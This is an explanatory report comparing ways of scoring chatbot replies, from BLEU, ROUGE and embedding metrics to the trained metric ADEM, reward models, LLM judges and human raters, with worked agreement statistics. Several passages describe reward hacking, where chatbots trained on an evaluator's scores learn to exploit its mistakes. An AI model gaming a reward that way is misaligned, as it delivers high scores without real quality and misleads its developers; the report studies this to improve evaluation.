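# Scoring chatbot replies: hand-built metrics compared with learned and human-feedback evaluators

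## What is being scored, and what kinds of evaluator are there?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The first chatbots followed hand-written rules. Current ones run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Developers need to know whether a chatbot's replies are good, usually for thousands of replies at a time, so they use an evaluator. An evaluator takes a conversation and a reply and returns a score, or takes two replies and returns a choice between them. It can be a formula, a trained model or a person.

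Some systems are easy to score. If a program sells train tickets, its owner can count the customers who end up with the right ticket. In *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) contrast such task-oriented systems with conversational ones, where it is unclear even which attributes of a conversation matter for quality. Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser (2017) note in *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* that social chat has no clear measure of task success.

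### Many good replies, no right one

A line of dialogue can have many good replies. Dialogue researchers call this the one-to-many problem. In a dataset used in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019), a caller tells an emergency operator, "I would like to report a break-in," and the operator replies, "When was this break-in?" "Was anything stolen?" or "I will send someone right away" would do as well. Gupta and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in such conversations, then had other workers rate a sample. The raters found 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

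Better chatbots have not removed the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort short English requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. It classified 26,070 of them, about three in four, as allowing many valid answers and 8,817 as allowing only one. The split depends on how the model distinguished the two groups.

This report uses the following example from here on. A user writes, "My deadline was moved up again. What should I do?" A person has written a reference reply, which an evaluator can compare with candidate replies: "Ask which of your other tasks can wait." There are four candidates.

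- A, direct: "Ask your boss which tasks can wait."
- B, creative: "Pack for it like a short trip."
- C, tangential: "Is this the third time this month?"
- D, nonsense: "Your other tasks can wait in Paris."

A nearly repeats the reference reply. B gives the same advice as a metaphor (take only what you need), which some users will like and others will want explained. C doesn't answer the question but responds to the word "again", which may point to the real problem. D is useless, but five of its seven words appear in the reference reply, while B and C share none, so a formula that counts shared words would score D above both.

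### Four kinds of evaluator, and the people behind them

| Evaluator | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic score | The reply, with a reference reply or the conversation | A number from a formula |
| Trained metric | The conversation and the reply, sometimes a reference reply | A prediction of how people would rate the reply |
| Reward model | The conversation and one reply, or two | A number, or written reasoning and a choice |
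| LLM judge | Instructions, the conversation, and one or two replies | A score or a choice, usually with a justification |
| People | Instructions, the conversation, and one or more replies | Ratings or choices |

A heuristic score comes from a formula or rule that its designers chose. The simplest kind counts the words a reply shares with a reference reply. Other formulas need no reference reply, which matters in live use, where nobody has written one. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe a formula from 2016 that adds up three weighted measures: how close a reply is in meaning to the previous turn, how far it departs from what the same speaker said earlier, and how unlikely it is to draw a response from a list of dull ones. The designers used their own judgement to choose the measures and weights, and nobody rates the replies.

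A trained metric learns its standard from data. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) collected crowdworkers' ratings, from 1 to 5, of the appropriateness of 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations. They trained a neural network called ADEM on part of this data. ADEM predicts a candidate reply's rating from the conversation, the reference reply and the candidate itself. For the deadline message, it should rate A highly and, if it has learned more than word matching, D much lower. Other trained metrics learn from examples of good and bad replies instead of ratings.

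A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same message and a label showing which one a person preferred. A scalar reward model takes the conversation and one reply and outputs only a number. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for evaluators, gets a preference from such a model by scoring each reply separately and choosing the one with the higher score. A generative reward model produces text, typically its reasoning and then a verdict, so getting a number from it takes an extra step. *GRAM* (2025) describes a method in which the language model writes a second reply for comparison, and the score, between 0 and 1, reflects the probability the model assigns to the verdict that the reply being scored is better.

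An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score replies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives templates for the three usual formats: rate one reply from 1 to 10, pick the better of two, or rate a reply against a reference answer. The prompt often includes a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, sometimes with weights. The boundary with generative reward models is blurry, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, counts prompted general-purpose models among them. A workable distinction is whether the model was trained on preference pairs.

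Han and Kim (2026) describe a careful judging run in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. In each prompt, they gave the judge a user's request and two replies without system names, and asked for a brief justification followed by a final line reading A, B or tie. They ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the replies, because order alone can change the verdict. A system won only if both runs picked it, and otherwise the result was a tie.

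The people who judge chatbot replies may be laboratory participants, ordinary users who leave feedback or, most often in research, crowdworkers. Some talk to the chatbot themselves, and others rate replies from a transcript. The term "human-feedback evaluators" covers both the people who rate or choose replies and the reward models that developers fit to their choices. In *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) consider human evaluation the most trustworthy kind, mainly because people take in the whole conversation. They also note that it is slow and expensive, that the wording of a question affects the answers, and that the same person may score differently in a different mood.

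People often disagree about how good a reply is, which affects what counts as a good result for an automatic evaluator. The usual practice of averaging several people's ratings into one "true" label hides this disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. All six raters gave the same score for how well a message described the change in only 8.5% of cases. The paper proposes holding out each human rater in turn, measuring how well that person matches the rest of the panel, and expecting an LLM judge to do as well. On three software benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies did not meet that standard overall. These were not chat replies, but the same comparison seems right for chat, since a machine has little to predict if one person's view of a reply hardly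 predicts another's.

### Three ways to count agreement

Suppose people rate the four deadline replies and an evaluator scores them as follows.

- People: A 5, B 4, C 3, D 1.
- Evaluator: A 0.9, B 0.4, C 0.6, D 0.1.

Rank correlation ignores the different scales and asks only whether the two lists put the replies in the same order. It runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exact reversal). Here the evaluator has B and C the wrong way round. Spearman's version, written ρ, works from the gap $d$ between the two ranks of each of $n$ items:

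$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 2}{4 \cdot 15} = 0.8$$

Kendall's version, τ, compares the items in pairs. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four replies make six pairs, so if five are in the same order and one is reversed, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The two versions give different numbers for the same mistake, so it matters which one a paper reports.

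Pairwise accuracy is plainer still: the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks the reply that people preferred.

- People: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D.
- Evaluator: the same, except C over B. Five of six is 83%.

Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so an evaluator with 60% accuracy is only 10 percentage points better than chance. With no ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.

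Cohen's kappa (κ) is for labels, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Two raters who accept almost everything will agree most of the time without either of them paying attention. Kappa subtracts that expected agreement $p_e$ from the observed agreement $p_o$ and rescales the rest:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Say two raters label 100 replies and agree on 80 of them.

- Each accepts 50 of the 100: chance alone gives 0.50, so κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60.
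- Each accepts 80 of the 100: chance alone gives 0.68, so κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.38.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) follows a common convention in calling kappa values of 0.2 to 0.4 "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate", and 0.6 or above "substantial". Human raters of chat often reach only moderate agreement. Gupta and colleagues removed crowdworkers whose kappa with the others fell below 0.2, and the rest still averaged only 0.43. Kappa's correction for chance agreement can also give misleading results when nearly all the labels are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, ratings of one quality matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet a weighted form of kappa was −0.11. When a kappa seems absurd, it helps to look at the raw agreement as well.

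### Scoring a reply and ranking a system

A developer can choose correctly between two chatbots even if the evaluator makes many mistakes, as long as those mistakes are random. Suppose chatbot X gives the better reply in 60% of exchanges, and an evaluator identifies the better reply 65% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random. X then wins 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of the verdicts. Its lead over an even split shrinks from ten points to three, but a thousand or so exchanges will usually still show that X is ahead. Mistakes that consistently favor one chatbot can reverse the result. If a bias toward chatbot Y's style also shifts five percentage points of the verdicts to Y, X drops to 48%, and collecting more data only makes the wrong result look more certain.

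This is why papers can report a low correlation for single replies and a high one for whole systems. ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.436 with human ratings reply by reply, and 0.954 after Lowe and colleagues averaged them by system. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the points lie to a straight line, not just whether the order matches. The second figure rests on only four points, one of them human writers, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, adds that including systems of widely different quality can raise the correlation even if the evaluator cannot tell the best systems apart, which is usually the comparison people care about.

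Han and Kim compared LLM judges with human voters on both single contests and system rankings. They had five current judges decide 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users see replies from two anonymous systems and vote for one. Every judge agreed poorly with the voters on single contests, with a median kappa of 0.22. When Han and Kim ranked the nine systems from these verdicts, two judges reached a τ of 0.89 with the human ranking, meaning that only two of the 36 possible pairs of systems were out of order. Another reached only 0.17, with 15 pairs out of order. Some of the disagreement on single contests must be noise in the human votes, since each contest had just one voter, and such noise largely averages out in a ranking. But the judges varied too much to assume that weak verdicts will add up to a sound ranking, and without human votes there is no easy way to tell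 which judges will rank well.

The gap also appears, in milder form, between judges. In *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots go beyond what the user asked for, three LLM judges agreed with one another at kappas of 0.35 to 0.46 on single labels, while their rankings of the chatbots correlated at 0.64 to 0.89. Agreement on rankings doesn't help much with the deadline message, because only reply-level agreement bears on whether B or C was the better reply to this user.

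### Scores for a report and scores for training

Some scores are used for reporting. Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, describe an LLM judge that scores about 50,000 retail chatbot records a day for helpfulness, tone and other qualities. As a check, four annotators labelled 12,980 records, with one label per record. The main agreement figures cover how requests were sorted by topic and whether translations were acceptable, so they lend little support to the tone scores. Even so, an error in these scores makes a dashboard figure wrong without changing how the chatbot behaves.

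An evaluator's mistakes can do more harm in training, where developers use its score as a reward. The chatbot produces replies, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Any kind of evaluator can fill this role. The three-part formula from 2016 did, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same rubric-based judges for evaluation and training. Because the algorithm favors whatever scores well, the chatbot can learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. If a scorer overrates replies like D, a report will contain a few odd numbers, but a chatbot trained on those scores may learn to talk about Paris.

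An evaluator that does well on a test of agreement may still train a chatbot badly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the standard benchmark tended to produce worse chatbots. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy is a good guide when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished replies. For full training, it found accuracy necessary but not sufficient. Similarly, *RRC* (2026) found that, with the same preference data, generative reward models ranked replies much better than scalar ones but brought only marginal gains when their output was used as a training score.

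*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared candidate LLM judges with human annotations of 50 samples before training dialogue models on a judge's scores. Even after considerable work on the prompt, the strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached correlations of only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. The paper therefore dropped both qualities from the reward and used similarity of meaning and completeness of information instead. The dialogue models still learned to exploit the judge.

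## How does a hand-built score work, and how closely does it follow human judgement?

The best-known heuristic scores for chatbot replies, BLEU and ROUGE, were developed for other tasks. BLEU was introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE in 2004 for automatic summarization. Both compare a program's text with a reference text written by a person. This is reasonable in translation, because the source text largely determines what a good translation has to say. Kumar M and colleagues attribute the scores' lasting popularity in these two fields to simplicity, efficiency and easy comparison across tasks. Dialogue researchers adopted the scores in the 2010s and also assumed that a good reply looks like the reference reply.

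### Counting shared words

BLEU works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length n, it takes the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference reply:

$$P_n = \frac{\sum_k \min(h(k,r),\,h(k,c))}{\sum_k h(k,c)}$$

Here $h(k,r)$ and $h(k,c)$ are the number of times the n-gram $k$ occurs in the reference $r$ and the candidate $c$. Because the formula uses the smaller count, repeating a matching word more often than it occurs in the reference earns no extra credit. For single words in the deadline example, A gets 6/7 (only "boss" is missing from the reference), D gets 5/7, and B and C get 0.

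Single words carry no information about order, so BLEU-N combines the shares for every length up to N:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_n\right)$$

The exponential is the geometric mean of the shares. The factor $b$ is a brevity penalty. Without it, the one-word reply "Wait" would get full marks on single words. $b$ equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise $e^{1-R/C}$, where $R$ and $C$ are the lengths of the reference and the candidate in words. All four deadline replies have seven words and the reference has eight, so $b$ is 0.87 for each.

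BLEU does worse here with longer n-grams. Only two of A's six word pairs occur in the reference ("tasks can" and "can wait"), while four of D's six do, because D copies the reference's last five words. D therefore beats A on BLEU-2. At the most common setting, N = 4, A scores zero because none of its four-word sequences match, and a single zero precision makes the geometric mean zero.

| Reply | Share of words in reference | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
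|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B, creative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, tangential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, nonsense | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

These figures leave out punctuation. If the full stop counts as a word, A's BLEU-4 rises from 0 to 0.35 and D's falls to 0.48. Many implementations also use smoothing, which replaces a zero share with a small positive value. BLEU's designers meant it for whole datasets with several references per item, where these details affect the score less than they do for one short reply.

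ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the candidate and reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A this is "ask … which … tasks can wait", and for D it is "your other tasks can wait". Both have five words, which is 5/7 of the candidate and 5/8 of the reference, and the harmonic mean of those shares is 0.67. So ROUGE-L gives the best reply and the useless one the same score. METEOR, another score from translation, also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches, which would raise the score of a close paraphrase but not of B or C.

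### Comparing word meanings

Some scores use word embeddings to try to compare replies by meaning rather than exact wording. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

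The embedding average takes the mean of all the word vectors in each text and then the cosine similarity of the two means. Word order drops out completely, so any shuffling of a reply gets the same score. Greedy matching keeps the words separate. It pairs each word $w$ in one text with the most similar word $v$ in the other, averages those similarities, and repeats the process in the opposite direction:

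$$G(r,c) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r}\max_{v \in c}\cos(e_w,e_v), \qquad GM = \frac{G(r,c)+G(c,r)}{2}$$

Here $e_w$ is the vector for word $w$ and $|r|$ is the number of words in $r$. Identical words have a similarity of 1, so as long as the remaining similarities are not negative, A scores at least (6/7 + 6/8)/2 = 0.80 and D at least (5/7 + 5/8)/2 = 0.67. B has no identical words, and "pack" and "trip" are probably not close enough to "tasks" and "wait" to make up the difference. Embeddings can place "job" close to "task", but B is good advice because of what it implies about the deadline, which the individual words don't convey.

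Newer versions use more capable language models to produce the vectors. BERTScore still compares individual words, but each word's vector depends on the sentence around it. Other methods produce one vector for a whole message. But all these methods still measure closeness to the reference, and C is a sensible reply because it takes the conversation in a different direction.

### Adding up relevance, tone and ethics

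Designers who care about more than relevance can score each quality separately and add the results. Suppose they choose weights of 0.5 for relevance, 0.3 for tone and 0.2 for ethics:

$$S = 0.5R + 0.3T + 0.2E$$

$R$ could be the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, $T$ a score from a list of words with emotional values, and $E$ the output of a ready-made toxicity classifier. None of the four deadline replies is rude or harmful, so we can give each full marks for tone and ethics.

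- A: 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.93
- D: 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.86
- B and C: 0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.50

The nonsense reply, D, comes a close second. Adjusting the weights, which is also a choice about values, can't put B or C ahead of it. Call the weight on relevance $w$. The tone and ethics terms are the same for every reply, so D leads B and C by $w \times 5/7$, which is positive for any positive $w$. Reducing $w$ only narrows the gap, and at zero all four replies tie, including A. To put B or C ahead, the designers need a better measure of relevance or a new term on which D scores badly.

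A sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. If D were offensive enough to get 0 for ethics, its total would still be 0.66, well above B and C. Designers can avoid that by making ethics a pass-or-fail test instead of a term in the sum, though D would still win if it were inoffensive.

Better weights can make a hand-built score follow human judgement somewhat more closely. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) combined existing scores, including some from LLM judges, and used a regression to fit the weights to human ratings, which strictly speaking makes the result a trained metric. The fitted sum had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings of content, compared with 0.58 for the best single score. The gain was larger for style, from 0.41 to 0.50. For content, the choice of component scores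 mattered much more than the weights.

### The 2016 test against human ratings

By the mid-2010s, researchers routinely used BLEU to compare chatbots, with little evidence that it worked for conversation. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested it along with METEOR, ROUGE-L and three embedding scores. They used casual chat from Twitter and technical help conversations about the Ubuntu operating system from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus.

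Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from each dataset and five replies to each conversation. One reply was a random line from elsewhere in the data, three came from different chatbot models, and a person wrote the fifth. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated all 100 replies per dataset from 1 (not appropriate or sensible) to 5 (very reasonable). Liu and colleagues dropped two raters who agreed too little with the others, then compared the average ratings with the scores.

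On Twitter, BLEU-2 did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. The embedding scores reached 0.21 to 0.23, and ROUGE-L only 0.12. On Ubuntu, no score had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings, and the strongest was −0.14, meaning that higher scores went with slightly lower ratings. This is probably because good Ubuntu answers contain specific technical words that the chatbots of the time rarely produced. With 100 replies per set, each of these figures could easily be off by almost 0.2, so BLEU-2's lead over the embedding scores is weak evidence that it is better. The low correlations overall are harder to excuse, since random lines and human-written replies should be easy to tell apart.

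Liu and colleagues split the raters into two random halves and compared the average ratings of each half. The correlation was about 0.95 on both sets, which shows that the ratings contained a stable signal that the formulas missed. A single judge shouldn't be expected to reach that correlation, because averaging over eleven or twelve people removes most of their individual differences. Pairs of raters had a median kappa of about 0.55.

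BLEU-2's 0.36 correlation with human judgement depended partly on punctuation and common words such as "the". When Liu and colleagues removed these, the correlation fell to 0.20. BLEU-4's correlation was 0.34, but only four replies scored above one billionth. Nearly all of its correlation came from smoothing, which let shorter matches affect the score slightly.

Reply length also affected the scores. Liu and colleagues split the Twitter replies into those within about six words of the reference's length and those further from it. BLEU-1 averaged 0.17 for the first group and 0.10 for the second, and BLEU-2 and METEOR were also lower for the second. People's average ratings were nearly the same (2.66 and 2.57, a difference well within chance). BLEU falls because a short reply incurs the brevity penalty and a long one contains more unmatched words. A chatbot could therefore raise its BLEU score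 by writing replies of typical length, without users finding it any better.

In one Twitter exchange, someone says they have never felt sadder and offers to tell the long story. In the reference reply, the other person says they have all day to listen. One candidate reply was "i know, i 'm just so happy for you", followed by a row of exclamation marks. People rated it poorly, but it got high embedding scores, probably because "happy" is close to "welcome" in the reference and both replies contain "i". Liu and colleagues suggested that such scores measure whether a reply is on the same topic as the reference, which would explain how a cruel reply can score well.

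### More reference replies

If one reference can't represent all the good replies, the obvious repair is to collect more. Gupta and colleagues compared each candidate with all the references for its message and kept only the highest score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \max_{r \in \text{references}} d(c,r)$$

where $d$ can be BLEU or any other score. One of their examples is a customer asking for the bill. A chatbot replies, "sure, i 'll grab it and be right with you", and people give it 5 out of 5. The original reference is "ok, how was everything ?", so BLEU-2 is only 0.03. Among four additional references are "i 'll get it right away" and "i 'll be right back with it", and BLEU-2 rises to 0.33.

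Going from one reference to five improved every score they tested. These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings, over 500 replies:

- BLEU-2: from 0.03 to 0.21
- METEOR: from 0.11 to 0.22
- Vector extrema, an embedding score that keeps the most extreme value in each position of the word vectors: from 0.19 to 0.28

Using several references helps, but the correlation is still weak. Adding more would not have changed this much, since the gains slowed after three to five references and had levelled off by about eight. The extra references were more useful for comparing systems. BLEU-2 ranked human-written replies below those of three of the four chatbots when it had one reference, but clearly first when it had several.

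For the deadline message, adding a second reference such as "Treat it like a short trip and pack light" would raise B's word share from 0 to 5/7, the same as D's. But someone would have to think of that metaphor first, and many others are possible. For C, the reference "How many times has this happened this month?" gives only 3/7. The formula keeps the highest score, so extra references can never lower D's score.

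Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *How to Choose How to Choose Your Chatbot*, collected references on a larger scale. Their dataset, MMSMR, has up to eight references per message, along with output from 1,750 chatbots that they trained with different settings. It has no human ratings, so it can't show whether eight references bring a score closer to human judgement. But the choice of score strongly affected which systems ranked near the top. On one set of messages, 48% of the systems were in the top tenth on at least one score. If the scores had agreed perfectly, that figure would have been 10%. The scores also agreed less on the top systems than on the full set.

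### Results with recent chatbots

Word overlap is still only loosely related to human judgement, although chatbots have improved greatly since 2016. Subasic and colleagues used dialogues written by professional script writers, with alternative next turns from models including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Annotators rated how closely each turn matched the script writer's. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.32 with the content ratings, even though the test favoured it by asking annotators to judge similarity to a reference, which is what ROUGE-L measures. Embeddings of whole messages had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.23 to 0.40 for LLM judges, which had no reference.

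Correlations are about as low when raters judge quality instead of similarity. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts graded answers from six leading models to questions about executive decisions. On 32 questions with an expert-written reference, BLEU correlated at 0.27 with the experts' scores, and a version of ROUGE-L at 0.37. Both metrics ranked Mistral Large last, as the experts did, but they were little use for ranking the better models. BLEU was the same for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, which the experts rated 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30 out of 5, and it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 above the experts' favorite, Fable 5.

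Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure for an ordinary information chatbot. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric*, they asked 75 students at an Indonesian institute to rate ChatGPT's answers to questions about the institute. Across 44 answers, ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the ratings. Most ratings were high for many questions, but the researchers picked answers to cover every rating from 1 to 4. That spread can inflate a correlation, so here too the true figure may be lower. By criterion, the correlation was 0.77 for clarity but only 0.03 for accuracy, which is odd because ROUGE-L compared the replies with verified answers. Each of those two figures rests on only ten or eleven answers, too few to support a firm conclusion.

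Overlap scores do better in some fields. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with the grades that people gave 45 solutions. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of written reports on dental and facial scans, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated with clinicians' preferences at 0.53 to 0.56. Law and medicine have fixed terms, and the *BenGER* graders were marking against a model solution, so a good answer had to resemble it. But a technical field is not enough by itself. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), the same kinds of score had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 with people's ratings of the relevance of legal answers. Overlap scores seem to depend on whether the good answers to a question share their wording, which they often don't in open conversation. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark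 for group conversations, includes a coherent, fitting reply that has low BLEU and BERTScore simply because it departs from the one reference.

Comparisons across these studies are only rough. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of the field, points out that researchers validate scores on different tasks, with different correlation measures and human ratings of uneven quality. It also finds that many validation studies report inconsistent correlations or none at all.

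Overlap can also rise without any visible gain in quality. In *When Metrics Disagree* (dated April 2024 but posted online in 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 2023 model, on synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. On 84 exchanges, BLEU rose more than sixfold, from 0.003 to 0.022. When GPT-4 judged replies to 20 queries, it rated the trained model slightly lower on accuracy, helpfulness and two other qualities, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Sun and colleagues call this a profound disagreement, which is too strong for 20 queries and no human ratings. The model may just have learned the phrasing of its training data. The reference replies came from the same collection, so this would raise BLEU whether or not the medical advice improved.

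In medicine, it can be dangerous when a reply matches the reference's wording but not its meaning. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, a 2025 survey, warns that a summary with a high ROUGE score may leave out a critical finding or invent facts, while two statements with the same clinical meaning may score very low. For example, if the reference is "You should stop the tablets", the reply "You should not stop the tablets" gives the opposite advice, yet five of its six words match.

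### What a formula still does well

None of this matters much when designers can state exactly what they want. A rule can check that a reply stays under 50 words, is in a format that other software can read, or includes a helpline number. Subasic and colleagues mention IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. Arnal and colleagues list other suitable tasks, including multiple-choice questions and code that an evaluator can run. For such checks, an LLM judge would be slower and more expensive, and could miscount the words.

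Readability formulas are a borderline case. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes their use on text for patients, where developers set a target reading level. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates that level from sentence and word length. It can flag an answer full of long medical terms, but it would also pass D, whose words are all short.

Overlap scores can serve as a first filter. Before their student survey, Lumbantoruan and colleagues used ROUGE-L to screen machine-written questions and answers against the source passages, then checked the facts by hand. The dental and facial scan study uses BLEU and ROUGE-L as fast stand-ins for preference and completeness, and leaves safety and correctness to experts. Overlap scores are also an easy way to notice that something has changed after a software update, though a sudden fall doesn't show whether the change is bad.

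With the settings fixed, the same reply always gets the same score, and anyone can trace how that score was calculated. D's 0.86 comes from five shared words and full marks for tone and ethics, so the designers can see what to fix. *MPCEval* uses this traceability by reporting several measures separately, so a human-written turn can score low on how closely it follows common conversational patterns and high on new content.

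A formula that can be inspected may still be a poor measure. Developers have used Distinct, which needs no reference, to measure variety in a chatbot's output. It is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n words) divided by the total number of n-grams. Gupta and colleagues compared Distinct with people's ratings of how much a chatbot's replies to the same message differed in meaning, and the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.02. Distinct measures only differences in wording, so a chatbot that strings random words together would score very well.

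## Does a metric trained on human ratings do better?

Scores from a metric trained on human ratings match human judgments more closely than those from a hand-built metric when the replies resemble its training data. The trained metric can lose much of this advantage on a new chatbot or a new kind of conversation. ADEM, a 2017 metric that predicts crowdworkers' ratings, shows both effects.

### How ADEM learns a score

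ADEM starts by turning the conversation, the reference reply and the candidate reply into vectors. The neural network that does this had already learned to predict the next message in Twitter conversations. Lowe and colleagues then left that network unchanged and used the ratings only to fit the scoring formula:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(c^{\top}Mx+r^{\top}Nx-\alpha\right)$$

The first term compares the candidate's vector $x$ with the conversation's vector $c$, and the second compares it with the reference's vector $r$. The constants α and β bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. ADEM learns the matrices $M$ and $N$, which determine which features of the vectors count. Each vector has 50 numbers, so the two matrices have 5,000 entries in total. The training set was 2,872 of the 4,104 rated replies, with one rating each.

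Training looks for the entries that minimize the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i(\text{score}_i-\text{human}_i)^2+\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the entries of $M$ and $N$. The last term penalizes large entries, which makes it harder for ADEM to fit the quirks of individual ratings.

On 616 replies kept for testing, ADEM's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.10 for ROUGE and 0.05 for BLEU-2. Before ADEM was trained on human ratings, the same vectors had a correlation of −0.09, so the improvement came from the ratings. A version that compared the candidate only with the reference reached 0.35, and one that compared it only with the conversation reached 0.37. The second result suggests that ADEM could give a good score to a reply like C in the deadline example, which fits the conversation but not the reference.

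ADEM also learns its raters' biases. People tend to rate short, generic replies highly because they suit many conversations. Lowe and colleagues balanced the training data by length to counter this, but still expected ADEM to favor generic replies.

### Replies from an unseen chatbot

Developers mostly want to score new chatbots, so the most important test is whether ADEM works on a chatbot that contributed nothing to its training data. The rated replies came from people and three programs. Two of the programs picked existing replies from a collection, one by matching words (TF-IDF) and the other with a neural network (the dual encoder). The third, HRED, wrote its own. Lowe and colleagues left out one source at a time, trained ADEM on the other three, and measured its rank correlation on the missing source's replies:

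- People: 0.216
- TF-IDF: 0.186
- HRED: 0.151
- Dual encoder: 0.026

Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM generalizes to every source except the dual encoder. That seems too strong, since the HRED result is not statistically significant either. Some of the drop from 0.43 probably occurs because replies from one source vary less in quality than replies from a mixture of good and bad sources, which lowers the correlation for any metric. Each figure also rests on only about 150 replies. But a developer who wants to know which of a new chatbot's replies are good would learn little from scores that correlate with human ratings at 0.15, and nothing from scores that correlate at 0.03.

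### Damaged replies, same score

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, took human replies from Twitter that raters had scored 4 or higher on average. They damaged or replaced these replies in various ways and had ADEM score the results.

| Reply | Average ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 |
| Same words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Same words, shuffled | 2.73 |
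| Nouns only | 2.73 |
| The preceding conversation, repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

The stock greeting beat the human reply in 87% of conversations. A chatbot that said nothing else would look better than people.

Reversing the words in each reply left ADEM's average score unchanged but changed individual scores. The correlation between the original and reversed scores was only 0.52, and 49% of the reversed replies scored higher than the originals. ADEM is therefore sensitive to word order, but it doesn't reliably score gibberish lower than the original reply.

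Sai and colleagues also searched 470,000 Twitter replies for the ones that ADEM would score highest in each conversation. In one example, someone says they are getting over a cold. The human reply, a wish that the cold clears up soon, got 2.9 from ADEM and 5 from people. An offer of something autographed, with a link, got 3.9 from ADEM and 1 from people. Across 250 such conversations, people gave ADEM's top choice an average of 1.9. A chatbot trained to maximize ADEM's score would carry out much the same search.

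### Why the scores stay near the middle

The scores for the original human replies in the audit averaged 2.75, with a standard deviation of only 0.34. Lowe and colleagues had also noticed that scores stayed close to the average, and attributed this to the use of squared error. Suppose half of all raters would give B, the packing metaphor, a 5 and the other half a 2. If the metric predicts 3.5, it is off by 1.5 either way, so the squared error is always 2.25. If it predicts 5, the squared error is 0 half the time and 9 the other half, which averages 4.5. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the ratings the reply might get, even if no rater would give that score.

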